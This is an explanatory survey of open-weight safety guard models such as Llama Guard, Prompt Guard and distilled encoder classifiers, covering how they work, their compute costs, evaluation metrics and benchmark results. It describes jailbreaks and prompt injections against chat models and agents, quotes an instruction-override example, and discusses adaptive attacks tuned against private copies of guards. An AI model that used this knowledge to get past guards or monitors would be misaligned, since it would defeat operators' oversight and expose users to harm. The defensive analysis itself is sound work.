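# Open-weight guard models, from small encoder classifiers to models that reason over a written policy

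## What a guard model does and how its errors and costs are counted

A guard model is a separate model whose only task is to check whether a user's message to a chat model, or the chat model's reply, breaks a safety policy. It outputs a verdict, often with a category of harm. The policy is the set of rules that defines a violation. Some developers fix the policy during training, usually as a taxonomy (a closed list of harm categories such as violence or self-harm), while others let the operator write it into the guard's input.

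Guard models descend from the classifiers that websites use against abusive posts. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues at Meta, 2023) gives four reasons why those older tools suit chatbots badly. None of the tools separated the risk in a user's message from the risk in the AI's reply, and each enforced one fixed policy. Companies offered them only as online services, so outsiders could not fine-tune them, and the underlying models were small. Meta instead fine-tuned a language model with 7 billion parameters and published its weights. Later open-weight guards range from encoders with well under a billion parameters to a 120-billion-parameter model that reasons over a written policy.

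### Why a chat model gets a second model beside it

Developers already train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but this training sometimes fails, especially against jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around it. In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) measured how much a guard helps. They sent 2,000 harmful jailbreak prompts to Tulu-2, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, and replaced its answer with a refusal whenever a guard flagged the prompt or the response. Without a guard, Tulu-2 complied with 79.8% of the prompts. That fell to 2.4% with their guard, WildGuard, but only to 53.1% with Llama Guard 2. Adding WildGuard to a copy of Tulu-2 with extra safety training cut compliance from 2.3% to 0.7% and raised refusals of harmless prompts from 1.2% to 1.7%.

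A good guard did about as well as safety training, and combining the two worked better than either alone. These results probably overstate how well both work, because the extra safety training used prompts from the same collection as the test, and some of WildGuard's training data came from the same method of writing jailbreaks.

A guard also catches some requests that the chat model would refuse anyway. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, set four guards to flag 1% of harmless prompts and found that they were 1.1 to 6.4 times as likely to catch a request that a chat model refuses as one that it answers. A guard's success rate on a list of harmful prompts therefore overstates the harm it prevents.

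Using a second model also has a practical advantage. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI, points out that an operator can update, calibrate and monitor a guard without changing the chat model. An operator who must ban a new kind of request can change the guard and leave the chat model's other behaviour as it was. Many operators could not retrain the chat model anyway, because they lack the money or access to its weights.

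### One request, from prompt to answer

An example from Inan and colleagues shows how a guard checks messages both to and from a chat model. A user asks how to buy a tiger in America. Before passing the message to the chat model, the operator's server sends it to the guard with an instruction to assess the user. Buying a tiger falls under none of the policy's categories, so the guard returns "safe" and the server passes the message on. The chat model then advises the user to steal a tiger from a zoo. Before showing the reply, the server sends the question and answer to the guard with an instruction to assess the AI. The guard returns "unsafe", in the category of criminal planning, and the server can show a stock refusal instead.

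Prompt classification means judging what the user sent, and response classification means judging what the AI system answered. Inan and colleagues treat them as different tasks because users mostly ask for information and AI systems mostly supply it. A prompt check runs before the chat model does any computation, but it cannot predict how the chat model will answer an innocent question. The server may block a flagged request, log it, send it to a different model or pass it to a human.

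Response classification fits awkwardly with chat services that display an answer word by word as the model writes it. The user sees an empty screen if the operator waits to check the full answer, and may already have read the harmful part if the operator checks afterwards. The Qwen Team (2025), in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, therefore built one version of its guard to check the answer during generation, which is called streaming moderation.

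### Encoders and decoders

Nearly all current guards are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. It then revises each list layer by layer, using information from other tokens through an operation called attention. The two architectures differ in which tokens attention can use.

In an encoder, every token draws on the whole text, to its left and its right. A small output layer, the classification head, then turns the result into one number per label, a logit. If exactly one label can apply, a function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

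p(label i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

where z_i is the logit of label i. If several labels can apply together, say "violence" and "hate", each logit z goes separately through the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), and each label gets its own probability. An encoder writes no text at all. Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026), in *GLiGuard*, built one with 0.3 billion parameters that can rate the safety of a prompt, 14 categories of harm and 11 jailbreak techniques in a single pass.

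A decoder, the architecture of chat models, processes each token using only the tokens before it and outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary that might come next. Software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A generative guard is a decoder fine-tuned to produce a verdict, for instance the word "unsafe" and a category code. The probability of that first word can also be used as a graded score, as Inan and colleagues do with Llama Guard. A reasoning guard works through intermediate steps before it produces a verdict.

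Zaratiana and colleagues consider the generative design wasteful because it uses billions of parameters and a sequence of output tokens for a classification problem. The earlier Llama Guard paper contains the counter-argument that a language model has a broad command of language and can follow instructions, so an operator can give it a policy it was not trained on.

### Prefill, decoding and the number of operations

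A decoder works in two phases. In prefill it processes the input. All the input tokens are known from the start, so the hardware can compute every position of a layer at once, in one large matrix multiplication, and then move to the next layer. In decoding it writes the output. Here the model cannot start on the third output token until it has produced the second, because the second is part of the third's input. Decoding is therefore sequential: one pass through the model for each further token, however much hardware is available. (Software stores the intermediate results for earlier tokens, so that each pass has to process only the newest one.)

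A simple estimate gives the arithmetic in either phase:

operations ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens

The factor of 2 comes from the one multiplication and one addition per token for each parameter in a weight matrix. The estimate counts only active parameters because mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token. It leaves out the computation needed to compare tokens with one another in attention, which is small for short inputs and grows with the length of the text.

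A guard with 8 billion parameters needs 2 × 8 billion × 500, or 8 trillion, operations to prefill an input of 500 tokens, policy included. An encoder of GLiGuard's size needs 0.3 trillion for the same input. If the larger guard then writes 300 tokens of reasoning, it needs another 4.8 trillion operations. That is fewer than prefill needed, but the writing usually takes much longer because it requires about 300 passes in sequence, and in each pass the hardware must fetch the model's weights from memory to process a single token. Serving many users at once lets them share each fetch, but each user still has to wait for the passes to run one after another.

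Prefill, the parallel pass over the input, produces the probabilities for the first output token. A generative guard that outputs only a one-token verdict therefore needs a single pass, as an encoder does, and the difference in compute between them depends on their sizes. Long outputs make a guard slow because each additional token needs another pass.

### Recall, precision, F1 and the threshold

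A violation counts as a "positive", so every item falls into one of four groups: violations that the guard flags (true positives, TP), violations that it misses (false negatives, FN), harmless items that it flags (false positives, FP) and harmless items that it passes (true negatives, TN). The usual measures are ratios of these counts.

- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of violations caught.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flags that are right.
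- False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of harmless items wrongly flagged.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the lower of the two. In *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested older filters on chatbot prompts. OpenAI's moderation service had a precision of 84.3% and a recall of 11.7%. The ordinary average of the two is 48%, but F1 was 20.6%. HateBERT, an encoder for abusive language, had high recall (77.3%) but low precision (6.3%), for an F1 of 11.6%.

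All four measures depend on a threshold set by the operator. Most guards can supply a score, the probability that the content is a violation, and content that scores above the threshold is flagged. A lower threshold catches more violations but also flags more harmless text. Many papers fix the threshold at 0.5. Karne instead ran each guard on 10,000 harmless prompts and set its threshold so that it flagged 1% of them, which allows guards to be compared at the same false-alarm rate.

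Two summary measures cover every threshold, so they don't require choosing one. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the probability that a random violation gets a higher score than a random harmless item. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is the average precision across levels of recall. Neither measures how the guard performs at the specific threshold an operator uses.

"F1" also has more than one meaning. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026) reports macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for seven harm categories. This measures whether a model names the right category, which is much harder than detecting that a prompt is harmful. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 has a macro-F1 between 0.55 and 0.59 on the paper's three sets of harmful prompts.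 When it is scored only on whether it blocks or passes a prompt, the paper's counts for the whole benchmark give an F1 of about 0.85.

### What happens when violations are rare

Recall and the false positive rate are each computed within one group, the harmful or the harmless items, so they do not change when the mix of the two changes. Precision does, and F1 with it. If π is the share of harmful requests,

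precision = recall × π / (recall × π + false positive rate × (1 − π))

The table shows the results for a guard with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate on a million requests, with three different mixes of harmful and harmless requests.

| Harmful share | Harmful requests | Caught | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (balanced test set) | 500,000 | 450,000 | 5,000 | 98.9% | 0.94 |
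| 7.1% | 71,000 | 63,900 | 9,290 | 87.3% | 0.89 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% | 0.15 |

The guard is the same in every row. The middle row uses the share of toxic prompts that Lin and colleagues found in a sample from a public chatbot demo in the spring of 2023. Commercial services seldom publish their share, which may be far lower. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) describes violations as rare enough to require active learning, which selects the texts that people should label.

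Whether 8% precision is tolerable depends on what happens after a flag. If the request goes to a human reviewer, the reviewer reads about twelve requests to find one violation, which may be acceptable. If the request is blocked, the operator refuses 9,990 harmless requests to stop 900 harmful ones. Improving precision mainly requires lowering the false positive rate, since recall has little room left to rise. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to fraud defences. In one of its cases, the defence stops 90% of attacks and lets through 99.9% of harmless interactions. At one attack per thousand interactions, its precision is 47.4%, so wrong flags still outnumber right ones even though the false positive rate is a tenth of that in the example above.

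Published precision figures can hide how much precision depends on the share of requests that are harmful. On the benchmark of da Cruz Filho and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 has a precision of 99.3%, a recall of 73.6% and a false positive rate of 4.8%. The precision is that high mostly because the benchmark holds 5,761 harmful prompts and only 600 harmless ones. If one request in a thousand were harmful, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of about 1.5%. That estimate is too low for everyday traffic, because many of the 600 harmless prompts deliberately resemble violations, and a guard should flag ordinary questions less often.

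### The public test sets

Almost every paper on guard models uses the same few test sets. The sample counts below come from *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026); other papers sometimes use a different portion of a set.

| Test set | Texts | What the labels record | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | Prompts, plain and jailbreak, each with a response | Harm in the prompt, harm in the response, and refusal | 1,725 |
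| ToxicChat | Real user prompts to the chatbot Vicuna | Toxic or not, with a separate flag for jailbreaks | 2,853 |
| OpenAI Moderation | Short English texts | A yes or no for each category, such as hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence | 1,680 |
| Aegis and Aegis 2.0 | Prompts; in 2.0 also responses | Safe or unsafe, and the categories of harm | 359 and 1,928 |
| HarmBench | Attack prompts, and responses to them | Harm in the prompt or in the response | 841 |
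| BeaverTails | Questions with a model's answers | Harm in the answer | 3,021 |
| XSTest | Responses to prompts that sound dangerous, some harmless and some not | Harm in the response, and refusal | 449 |

Two smaller names often enter the averages as well: SimpleSafetyTests, 100 plainly harmful prompts, and SafeRLHF, 2,000 samples with labels on the response.

An average over these sets combines scores that measure different things. The prompts in HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests are all harmful by design. Without harmless items there can be no false positives, so precision is always 1, F1 reduces to 2 × recall / (1 + recall), and a guard that flagged every message would score perfectly. XSTest is designed to expose guards like this with prompts that use alarming words innocently, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a Python process. Rao and colleagues added the responses and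 their labels, including one for refusal, because an answer to that question is harmless whether the chat model helps or needlessly declines. The sets also define harm differently, so a guard that follows one set's rules can lose points on another.

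## Prompt Guard: an encoder with 86 million parameters that detects attacks on the prompt

Prompt Guard, a family of small encoder classifiers from Meta, detects text written to take control of the language model that processes it. Most public test sets instead record whether a text is harmful. Meta released the first version in 2024 and version 2, which comes in two sizes, in April 2025. On its documentation page, *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, Meta says developers should migrate to version 2 for all uses.

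### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is a message in which the user tries to override the safety rules built into a chat model. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker places in outside material, such as a web page, an email or the output of a tool, that the chat model reads while working on a user's request. The user is often the victim of an injection. Injections can succeed because software joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the outside material into one text, and the chat model may follow an instruction from any part of it.

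Version 2 labels a text "malicious" if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, and "benign" otherwise. According to Meta's model card, *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*, the label does not depend on whether the request is harmful or the attack is likely to work. By that definition, a direct question about how to build a bomb is benign, and a demand to ignore all earlier instructions and write a poem is malicious. Prompt Guard has no taxonomy of harms, does not accept a written policy, and does not judge whether a chat model's response is harmful. An operator who wants to screen topics or responses also needs another guard.

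### From text to score

Meta built the 86M model on mDeBERTa-v3-base, a multilingual encoder from Microsoft. Microsoft pre-trained it on 2.5 terabytes of text, according to *DeBERTaV3* (2021). Meta then fine-tuned it on harmless web text, ordinary prompts and instructions, and known jailbreaks and injections. The fine-tuning data also included injections Meta generated and attacks its testers found against earlier versions.

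Like other encoders, Prompt Guard classifies a text in a single pass. It needs only the text to be checked, without a template or instructions. The model looks up each token in a table of word embeddings, which holds one list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. Its layers process these numbers, and its classification head then gives each label a probability.

The "86M" in the name counts only the parameters in the encoder's layers, called the backbone. Meta's card for version 1, *Prompt-Guard-86M*, lists another 192 million for the word embeddings. The embedding table is this large because the encoder covers about 100 languages with a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens, according to *ADBCMM* (2021), a paper on acronyms that uses the same encoder. Each token's embedding therefore has 192 million / 250,000 = 768 numbers.

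Leaving out the embeddings is reasonable when estimating speed, because looking up a row of a table requires no multiplication. At an estimated two operations per parameter per token, a full input of 512 tokens takes 2 × 86 million × 512, or about 88 billion operations. A guard with 8 billion parameters needs roughly 90 times as many for the same text. The hardware must still hold all 278 million parameters in memory, where they take up about 1.1 gigabytes at 32 bits each.

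Prompt Guard can read at most 512 tokens at once. Meta recommends splitting longer texts into segments and scanning them in parallel, so that an attack anywhere in the text can trigger a flag. Splitting also makes a false alarm more likely, which Meta does not mention. A web page of 5,000 tokens makes ten segments, and if each harmless segment had an independent 1% chance of being flagged, 9.6% of harmless pages of that length would contain at least one flagged segment (1 − 0.99^10). An operator who scans long documents therefore needs a higher threshold than one who scans short messages.

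### Why version 2 dropped a label

Version 1 had three labels: benign, jailbreak and injection. The injection label covered any instruction to a language model that seemed out of place, even a polite one, such as a request on a web page to recommend one product above all others. Meta intended operators to score users' messages by the probability of "jailbreak" alone, because users routinely give chat models instructions. Web pages and tool outputs should rarely contain instructions to a language model, so operators would apply a stricter filter to them by adding the probabilities of "jailbreak" and "injection". In Meta's sample code, a tool result that reports a successful login gets a combined score of 0.02, while one that contains an instruction to send the user to a certain website to reset a password gets 0.97.

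Version 2 has only the labels "benign" and "malicious", because Meta found the injection label "too broad to be useful" in practice. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025), the paper on Meta's wider set of tools for protecting AI agents, attributes the problem to missing context. Whether an instruction is out of place depends on what the user asked for and what the application is for, and neither is part of the classifier's input. For example, an email that asks its reader to forward an invoice may be an attack or ordinary office work. Version 1 raised too many false alarms in such cases.

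The narrower definition improves precision but excludes injections that contain no explicit override attempt. For these, Chennabasappa and colleagues recommend AlignmentCheck, an experimental tool in which a large language model compares each of an agent's actions with the user's original request.

### The loss function of version 2

Classifiers usually learn by minimising cross-entropy, which for one training example is −log p(correct label). This loss approaches but never reaches zero as the probability approaches 1. Training can therefore keep lowering the loss by pushing the logits further apart on examples the model already classifies correctly. The model can become extremely confident about the kinds of harmless prompt in its training data without learning to recognise other kinds.

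Meta adapted a remedy from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, who studied how to notice when an input differs from the training data. They compute a quantity called energy from the logits. With two labels, and a scaling constant set to 1, it is

E(x) = −log(exp(z_benign) + exp(z_malicious))

The larger logit dominates the sum, so the energy is close to that logit with its sign reversed. If a prompt has logits of 10 for benign and 2 for malicious, softmax gives a 99.97% probability of benign. Logits of 4 and −4 give the same probability, because softmax depends only on the difference between the logits. But the energy is about −10 in the first case and −4 in the second, because it also depends on the size of the logits.

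Liu and colleagues add two penalties to cross-entropy during fine-tuning:

loss = cross-entropy + λ × [average of max(0, E(familiar) − m_in)² + average of max(0, m_out − E(unfamiliar))²]

The constant λ sets the weight of the two penalties. The first applies when a familiar input has energy above the limit m_in, and the second when an unfamiliar input has energy below m_out. Training therefore separates the energies of the two groups. The experiments used image classifiers and a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images. With energy as the score, a classifier without this fine-tuning accepted 33.0% of unfamiliar images on average, and fine-tuning cut this to 3.3%.

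Prompt Guard 2 uses a modified form of the energy loss from Liu and colleagues. Meta says the loss penalises "large negative energy predictions on benign prompts", to stop the model from overfitting to the harmless examples in its training data. Meta gives no formula, but the description fits a term such as max(0, m − E(benign))², where m is a margin. Liu and colleagues do the opposite with familiar inputs and push their energy down.

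The reason such a penalty would improve the scores is not obvious. Subtracting 6 from both logits in the example above turns 10 and 2 into 4 and −4, which raises the energy but leaves the probabilities unchanged. Any benefit must come from how the penalty changes training, or from details that Meta has not published. Meta credits the loss function with the large gain in recall reported below, but version 2 also had more training data, a narrower definition of an attack and a tokenizer hardened against manipulated text, and Meta reports no experiment that changes only the loss.

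### Meta's tests of jailbreak detection

Meta compared the versions on a private benchmark built from datasets it had not used in training. The multilingual part consists of the same prompts machine-translated into eight other languages. The times are for one 512-token input on an A100 data-centre GPU.

| Model | Recall at a 1% false positive rate (English) | AUROC (English) | AUROC (multilingual) | Time per classification |
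|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 21.2% | .987 | .983 | 92.4 ms |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 97.5% | .998 | .995 | 92.4 ms |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 88.7% | .995 | .942 | 19.3 ms |

The two 86M models take the same time because they share an encoder. The 22M model uses a smaller one, DeBERTa-xsmall, which Microsoft did not pre-train on many languages, and its multilingual result suffers accordingly. (Chennabasappa and colleagues print the English AUROC of the 86M model as .98, probably because a digit went missing.)

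Version 1 looks excellent by AUROC and nearly useless by recall. Both figures can be right because AUROC averages over all pairs of an attack and a harmless prompt, so a few badly scored harmless prompts hardly affect it. For example, a guard that scores 1.3% of harmless prompts above every attack, and the rest below every attack, has an AUROC of exactly .987. But to hold false alarms to 1%, the operator must set the threshold among that 1.3%, above every attack, so recall is zero.

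Version 1 behaved this way to a lesser degree. In an earlier Meta test on unfamiliar English jailbreaks, it caught 97.5% of attacks but also flagged 3.9% of harmless prompts. Most harmless prompts scored well below the attacks, but a small share scored just as high. Version 1 would have worked quite well for an operator who could accept false alarms on 4% of harmless prompts, but that rate is far too high for a busy service. Version 2 lowers it.

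Even so, if one prompt in a thousand is an attack, the 86M model's figures imply that only about 9% of the prompts it flags are attacks. Meta's benchmark is also private, so outsiders cannot repeat the test, and Meta did not run competing models on it.

In the earlier tests, version 1 did best on prompts from the same datasets as its training examples, catching 99.9% of jailbreaks with 0.4% false alarms. It caught 91.5% of the translated jailbreaks, with 5.3% false alarms, and 71.4% of injections hidden in documents from another collection, with 1.0% false alarms.

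### AgentDojo: injections against AI agents

An agent is a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as an email account or a web browser. AgentDojo, a public benchmark, pairs 97 such tasks with attempts to hijack the agent through the outputs of its tools. It measures the share of tasks that the agent completes, called utility, and the share of attacks that succeed. A guard should reduce the share of successful attacks without reducing utility, since a false alarm can stop a legitimate task.

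Meta set each guard's threshold so that false alarms reduced the agent's utility by 3%, then measured the share of attacks prevented. The 86M Prompt Guard 2 model prevented 81.2% and the 22M model 78.4%, compared with 67.6% for Prompt Guard 1. Three open classifiers from other developers, ProtectAI, Deepset and LLM Warden, prevented between 12.9% and 22.2%. The 22M model prevented almost as many attacks as the 86M model and is nearly five times as fast.

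Chennabasappa and colleagues also report how Prompt Guard 2 works together with AlignmentCheck, which in this test used Meta's much larger Llama 4 Maverick.

| Protection | Attacks that succeed | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 7.5% | 47.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% | 43.1% |
| Both | 1.8% | 42.7% |

Prompt Guard alone prevents 57% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed and lowers utility by 1.5%. The 57% is below the 81.2% in the model card, probably because the threshold was higher, which would also explain the smaller loss of utility. AlignmentCheck stops more attacks but interrupts more legitimate work. It is also slow, with two checks in one logged example taking 0.9 and 1.5 seconds.

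These results favour a detector of explicit attacks. In this combined test, the researchers replayed recorded sessions of ten language models rather than running live agents, and they counted an attack as stopped if a guard flagged the session at any point. The attacks were all of one type, and nobody had adapted them to the guard. Chennabasappa and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark covers a narrow class of attacks and that Prompt Guard alone may not suffice against a wider range.

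### The limits that Meta states

Meta writes in the card for version 1 that Prompt Guard "is not immune to adaptive attacks", and repeats the warning in other words in the card for version 2. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs with the defence in mind. Open weights make this easier, because an attacker can run a private copy of the guard and test attempts against it without being noticed. None of the figures above measures how the guard performs against an attacker who does this.

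Meta still considers the guard worth using because less motivated attackers use common techniques, which are easy to detect, and a record of flags helps an operator identify repeat offenders. A determined attacker needs a text that both gets past the guard and works on the chat model. Meta adds that jailbreaks elaborate enough to defeat safety training tend to be easier for the classifier to detect.

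The other limit is that the same prompt may be an attack in one product and normal use in another, so the best threshold and even the right label can vary. Meta recommends fine-tuning the model on examples from the operator's own traffic. This is realistic for most companies because, according to Meta, a model this small can be fine-tuned and run without a GPU.

### Small students of Llama Guard 3

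Prompt Guard needs little compute partly because it doesn't check for harmful topics. In 2026, da Cruz Filho and colleagues tried to make that check light enough to run on an ordinary processor (CPU). They used distillation, which trains a small model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. Their teacher was the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3, a generative guard. Their recipe covers only seven categories of harm and leaves out jailbreak and injection detection.

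The teacher labelled about 97,000 prompts from 24 public datasets, which took 7.9 hours on a small GPU. It often missed personal data and passed some prompts from collections that contain only harmful ones, so the researchers corrected both problems. They then trained students of several designs, mainly on the roughly 75,000 prompts whose licences allow commercial use. Each student scores each category separately, and a prompt counts as safe if every score is below 0.5. The test labels came from the benchmarks' own categories, not from the teacher, so a student could in principle score higher than the teacher.

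| Model | Parameters | Macro-F1, standard prompts | Macro-F1, adversarial prompts | False positive rate | Median time on a desktop CPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (teacher) | 8 billion | .556 | .588 | 4.8% | not measured |
| Qwen2.5 (generative) | 0.5 billion | .503 | .568 | 3.8% | 128 ms |
| DistilBERT (encoder) | 66 million | .500 | .618 | 10.3% | 24 ms |
| MiniLM (encoder) | 22 million | .499 | .596 | 20.7% | 8 ms |
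| Logistic regression on word and letter sequences | – | .529 | .533 | 25.2% | 1 ms |

The encoders match a teacher more than a hundred times their size on adversarial prompts, within the margin of error. DistilBERT blocks 77.1% of all harmful prompts, compared with the teacher's 73.6%, but it also blocks twice as many harmless prompts as the teacher. Since every model used a threshold of 0.5, part of DistilBERT's higher recall may simply come from flagging more prompts overall. The paper doesn't compare the models at equal false positive rates, which would settle this.

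The generative student has the fewest false alarms, though only slightly fewer than the teacher: it wrongly flags 23 of 600 prompts, and the teacher wrongly flags 29. The student's time in the table is for a version compressed to 8 bits per parameter, whose macro-F1 on standard prompts drops to .467.

About two thirds of the prompts are safe, and some categories are rare, with only about 1,300 examples of self-harm. The researchers therefore gave rare categories more weight during training, in proportion to the square root of the ratio of negative to positive examples, up to a limit of 12. A small test model caught 48.7% of harmful prompts with these weights and 26.0% without them.

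All the models, including the teacher, have a recall of only about 14% on harmful advice. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues conclude that the category is badly defined, because models of such different sizes fail in the same way. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the students learned from the teacher's labels and would share its failure even if the category were well defined.

### Reflex-Guard: a general encoder with a separate classifier

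Another way to save effort is to train only a small classifier on the output of an existing encoder. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) does this with BGE-small, a 33-million-parameter model that turns a text into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. Simple rules decode certain disguised text before it reaches the encoder. Of the seven classifiers tested on the embeddings, the simplest, logistic regression, learns only 385 values (one weight per number and a constant), so an operator could retrain it quickly on new examples.

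The training set had 13,000 harmful and 13,000 harmless prompts, and the test set had 4,568 others. The best classifier, which combines many small decision trees, had a recall of 95.9% and a precision of 95.2% at a threshold of 0.25. Logistic regression came close, with a recall of 94.7% and a precision of 93.6%. The embeddings evidently contain most of the information needed to separate these harmful and harmless prompts.

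That may not amount to detecting harm, because all the harmless prompts came from one collection and all the harmful ones from others. A classifier could score well by recognising the style of a collection. The reported results also conflict on false alarms. A precision of 95.2% implies about 120 false alarms among the 2,000 harmless test prompts, but the paper reports that none of those prompts scored above 0.027, which would mean there were no false alarms.

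Detection was also sensitive to the threshold. The classifier caught every example from two families of disguised attack but none of the 60 examples from a third, whose scores averaged 0.05. Lowering the threshold to 0.03 caught all 60, and Ahmed and colleagues suggest using this lower threshold when a prompt shows signs of the third family. They report that this adds no false alarms, but they base that claim on the same doubtful scores for harmless prompts.

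The abstract reports 95.9% recall at 37.6 milliseconds, but the two figures come from different classifiers. The one with 95.9% recall took about 45 milliseconds for its main steps and 70 on average for the whole process, and the slowest 1% of prompts took more than 460. These times come from a T4, an inexpensive data-centre GPU, and the paper gives none for a CPU. DistilBERT's time of 24 milliseconds on a six-core desktop processor is therefore better evidence that a check for harmful prompts can run without a GPU.

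## Llama Guard: a chat model fine-tuned to write a verdict

Llama Guard 3, the teacher in the distillation experiment above, belongs to a series of generative guards that Meta began releasing in December 2023. For the first version, Inan and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to judge whether a conversation breaks any of a list of rules. The rules are part of the input, so an operator can edit them without retraining the model.

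### The input and the output

The table shows the input's four parts for the reply in the tiger example, with the category list cut to three entries, as in the paper's illustration.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Task | Check the AI's messages for unsafe content under the policy below |
| Policy | O1: Violence and Hate; O2: Sexual Content; O3: Criminal Planning; each with a description of what is and is not allowed |
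| Conversation | The user's question about buying a tiger, and the AI's advice to steal one from a zoo |
| Output format | "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line; if unsafe, the codes of the violated categories on the second |
| **Llama Guard's output** | **"unsafe", then "O3" on the next line** |

To check the user's message instead, the operator changes a few words of the instruction, and the same model does both jobs.

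"Safe" and "unsafe" are each a single token in Llama 2's vocabulary, so the first output token contains the whole verdict. The guard's score is the softmax probability of "unsafe" at that position, computed over the whole vocabulary. Fine-tuning should leave almost all the probability on the two verdict words. If "unsafe" has a logit of 2, "safe" has a logit of 0 and all other tokens are negligible, the score is e² / (e² + 1), or 0.88. An operator would flag this message at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9. The score is available after prefill, so an operator who doesn't need the category can stop there.

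The category codes come after the verdict, so they cannot influence it, and this format gives them no separate scores. To score a single category, Inan and colleagues included only that category in the policy and again took the probability of "unsafe". Scoring six categories this way takes six runs, while an encoder with a sigmoid output for each label needs one.

### Training on six categories

To build the dataset, Meta took the opening messages of conversations that Anthropic had collected to study harmlessness and had an internal Llama model write responses, some compliant and some refusing. Meta's red team, which looks for ways to make AI systems misbehave, then labelled each prompt and each response as safe or unsafe and assigned a category. Meta used three quarters of the resulting 13,997 labelled pairs for training and the rest for testing.

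| Category | Prompts | Responses | AUPRC, prompts | AUPRC, responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence and hate | 1,750 | 1,909 | .857 | .835 |
| Sexual content | 283 | 347 | .692 | .787 |
| Criminal planning | 3,915 | 4,292 | .927 | .933 |
| Guns and illegal weapons | 166 | 222 | .798 | .716 |
| Regulated or controlled substances | 566 | 581 | .944 | .922 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 89 | 96 | .842 | .943 |
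| Safe | 7,228 | 6,550 | – | – |

The results for rare categories are imprecise. A quarter of the self-harm responses is about 24 examples.

Some of the rules are stricter than a reader might guess from the category names. If a user expresses an intent to self-harm, any response that does not point to health resources is a violation, even a wholly supportive one. The "Criminal planning" category applies only to content that fits no other category.

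Training minimises cross-entropy over the output tokens alone, as Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4*, describe for the whole line:

loss = −Σ_t log p(y_t | input, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

where y_t is token number t of the correct verdict. The model therefore learns to write verdicts and not to imitate the conversations it checks. Training took 500 steps, roughly one pass through the data, on a single machine with eight A100 GPUs.

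A model trained this way could memorise the six categories and ignore the policy in its input. Inan and colleagues altered the examples to prevent this. In some, they removed categories that the content did not violate. In others, they removed every category that it did violate and changed the correct answer to "safe". The advice to steal a tiger, for example, is labelled safe once "criminal planning" is gone from the list. They also shuffled the category numbers. These changes teach the model to ignore known categories that are missing from the policy, but not to apply a definition it has never seen, because the definitions stayed the same.

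### Results against older moderation tools

Inan and colleagues used the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) to compare Llama Guard with two online moderation services. For each public test set, they replaced the policy in Llama Guard's input with that set's own categories.

| Model | Meta's prompts | Meta's responses | OpenAI Moderation | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | .945 | .953 | .847 | .626 |
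| OpenAI's moderation service | .764 | .769 | .856 | .588 |
| Perspective (Google) | .728 | .699 | .787 | .532 |

Llama Guard's lead on Meta's own test set is large partly because the same red team labelled the training and test examples under the same policy. OpenAI's service has a similar advantage on the OpenAI Moderation set, where it is slightly ahead. ToxicChat is the fairest of these comparisons because none of the three systems had trained on it, and Llama Guard's lead there is much smaller.

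GPT-4, given the policy as an instruction without fine-tuning, caught 94.7% of the harmful prompts in Meta's test set, compared with 86.4% for Llama Guard. It also raised more false alarms, with a precision of 71.7% compared with Llama Guard's 88.0%. Llama Guard did better on both measures when classifying responses.

### How far the policy could change

The central claim for Llama Guard was that an operator could give it a new taxonomy in the input. Inan and colleagues tested this on the OpenAI Moderation set, first with Llama Guard's own categories, then with OpenAI's categories and a short description (zero-shot prompting), and finally with two to four examples added for each category, some of them harmless texts that resemble violations (few-shot prompting).

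| Policy in Llama Guard's input | AUPRC |
|---|---|
| Its own six categories | .837 |
| OpenAI's categories | .847 |
| OpenAI's categories with examples | .872 |
| OpenAI's moderation service, for comparison | .856 |

Changing the categories raised the score by 0.010, and the examples raised it by another 0.025. Llama Guard achieved most of its score with the original policy because both companies object to much the same content. The experiment is therefore little evidence of how the guard would perform for an operator whose rules differ sharply from Meta's. It also counts an answer as correct if the guard flags a text under the wrong category. Scores were lower when the researchers required the right category. Llama Guard's taxonomy, for instance, does not separate hate from violence and has no specific guidance on harassment.

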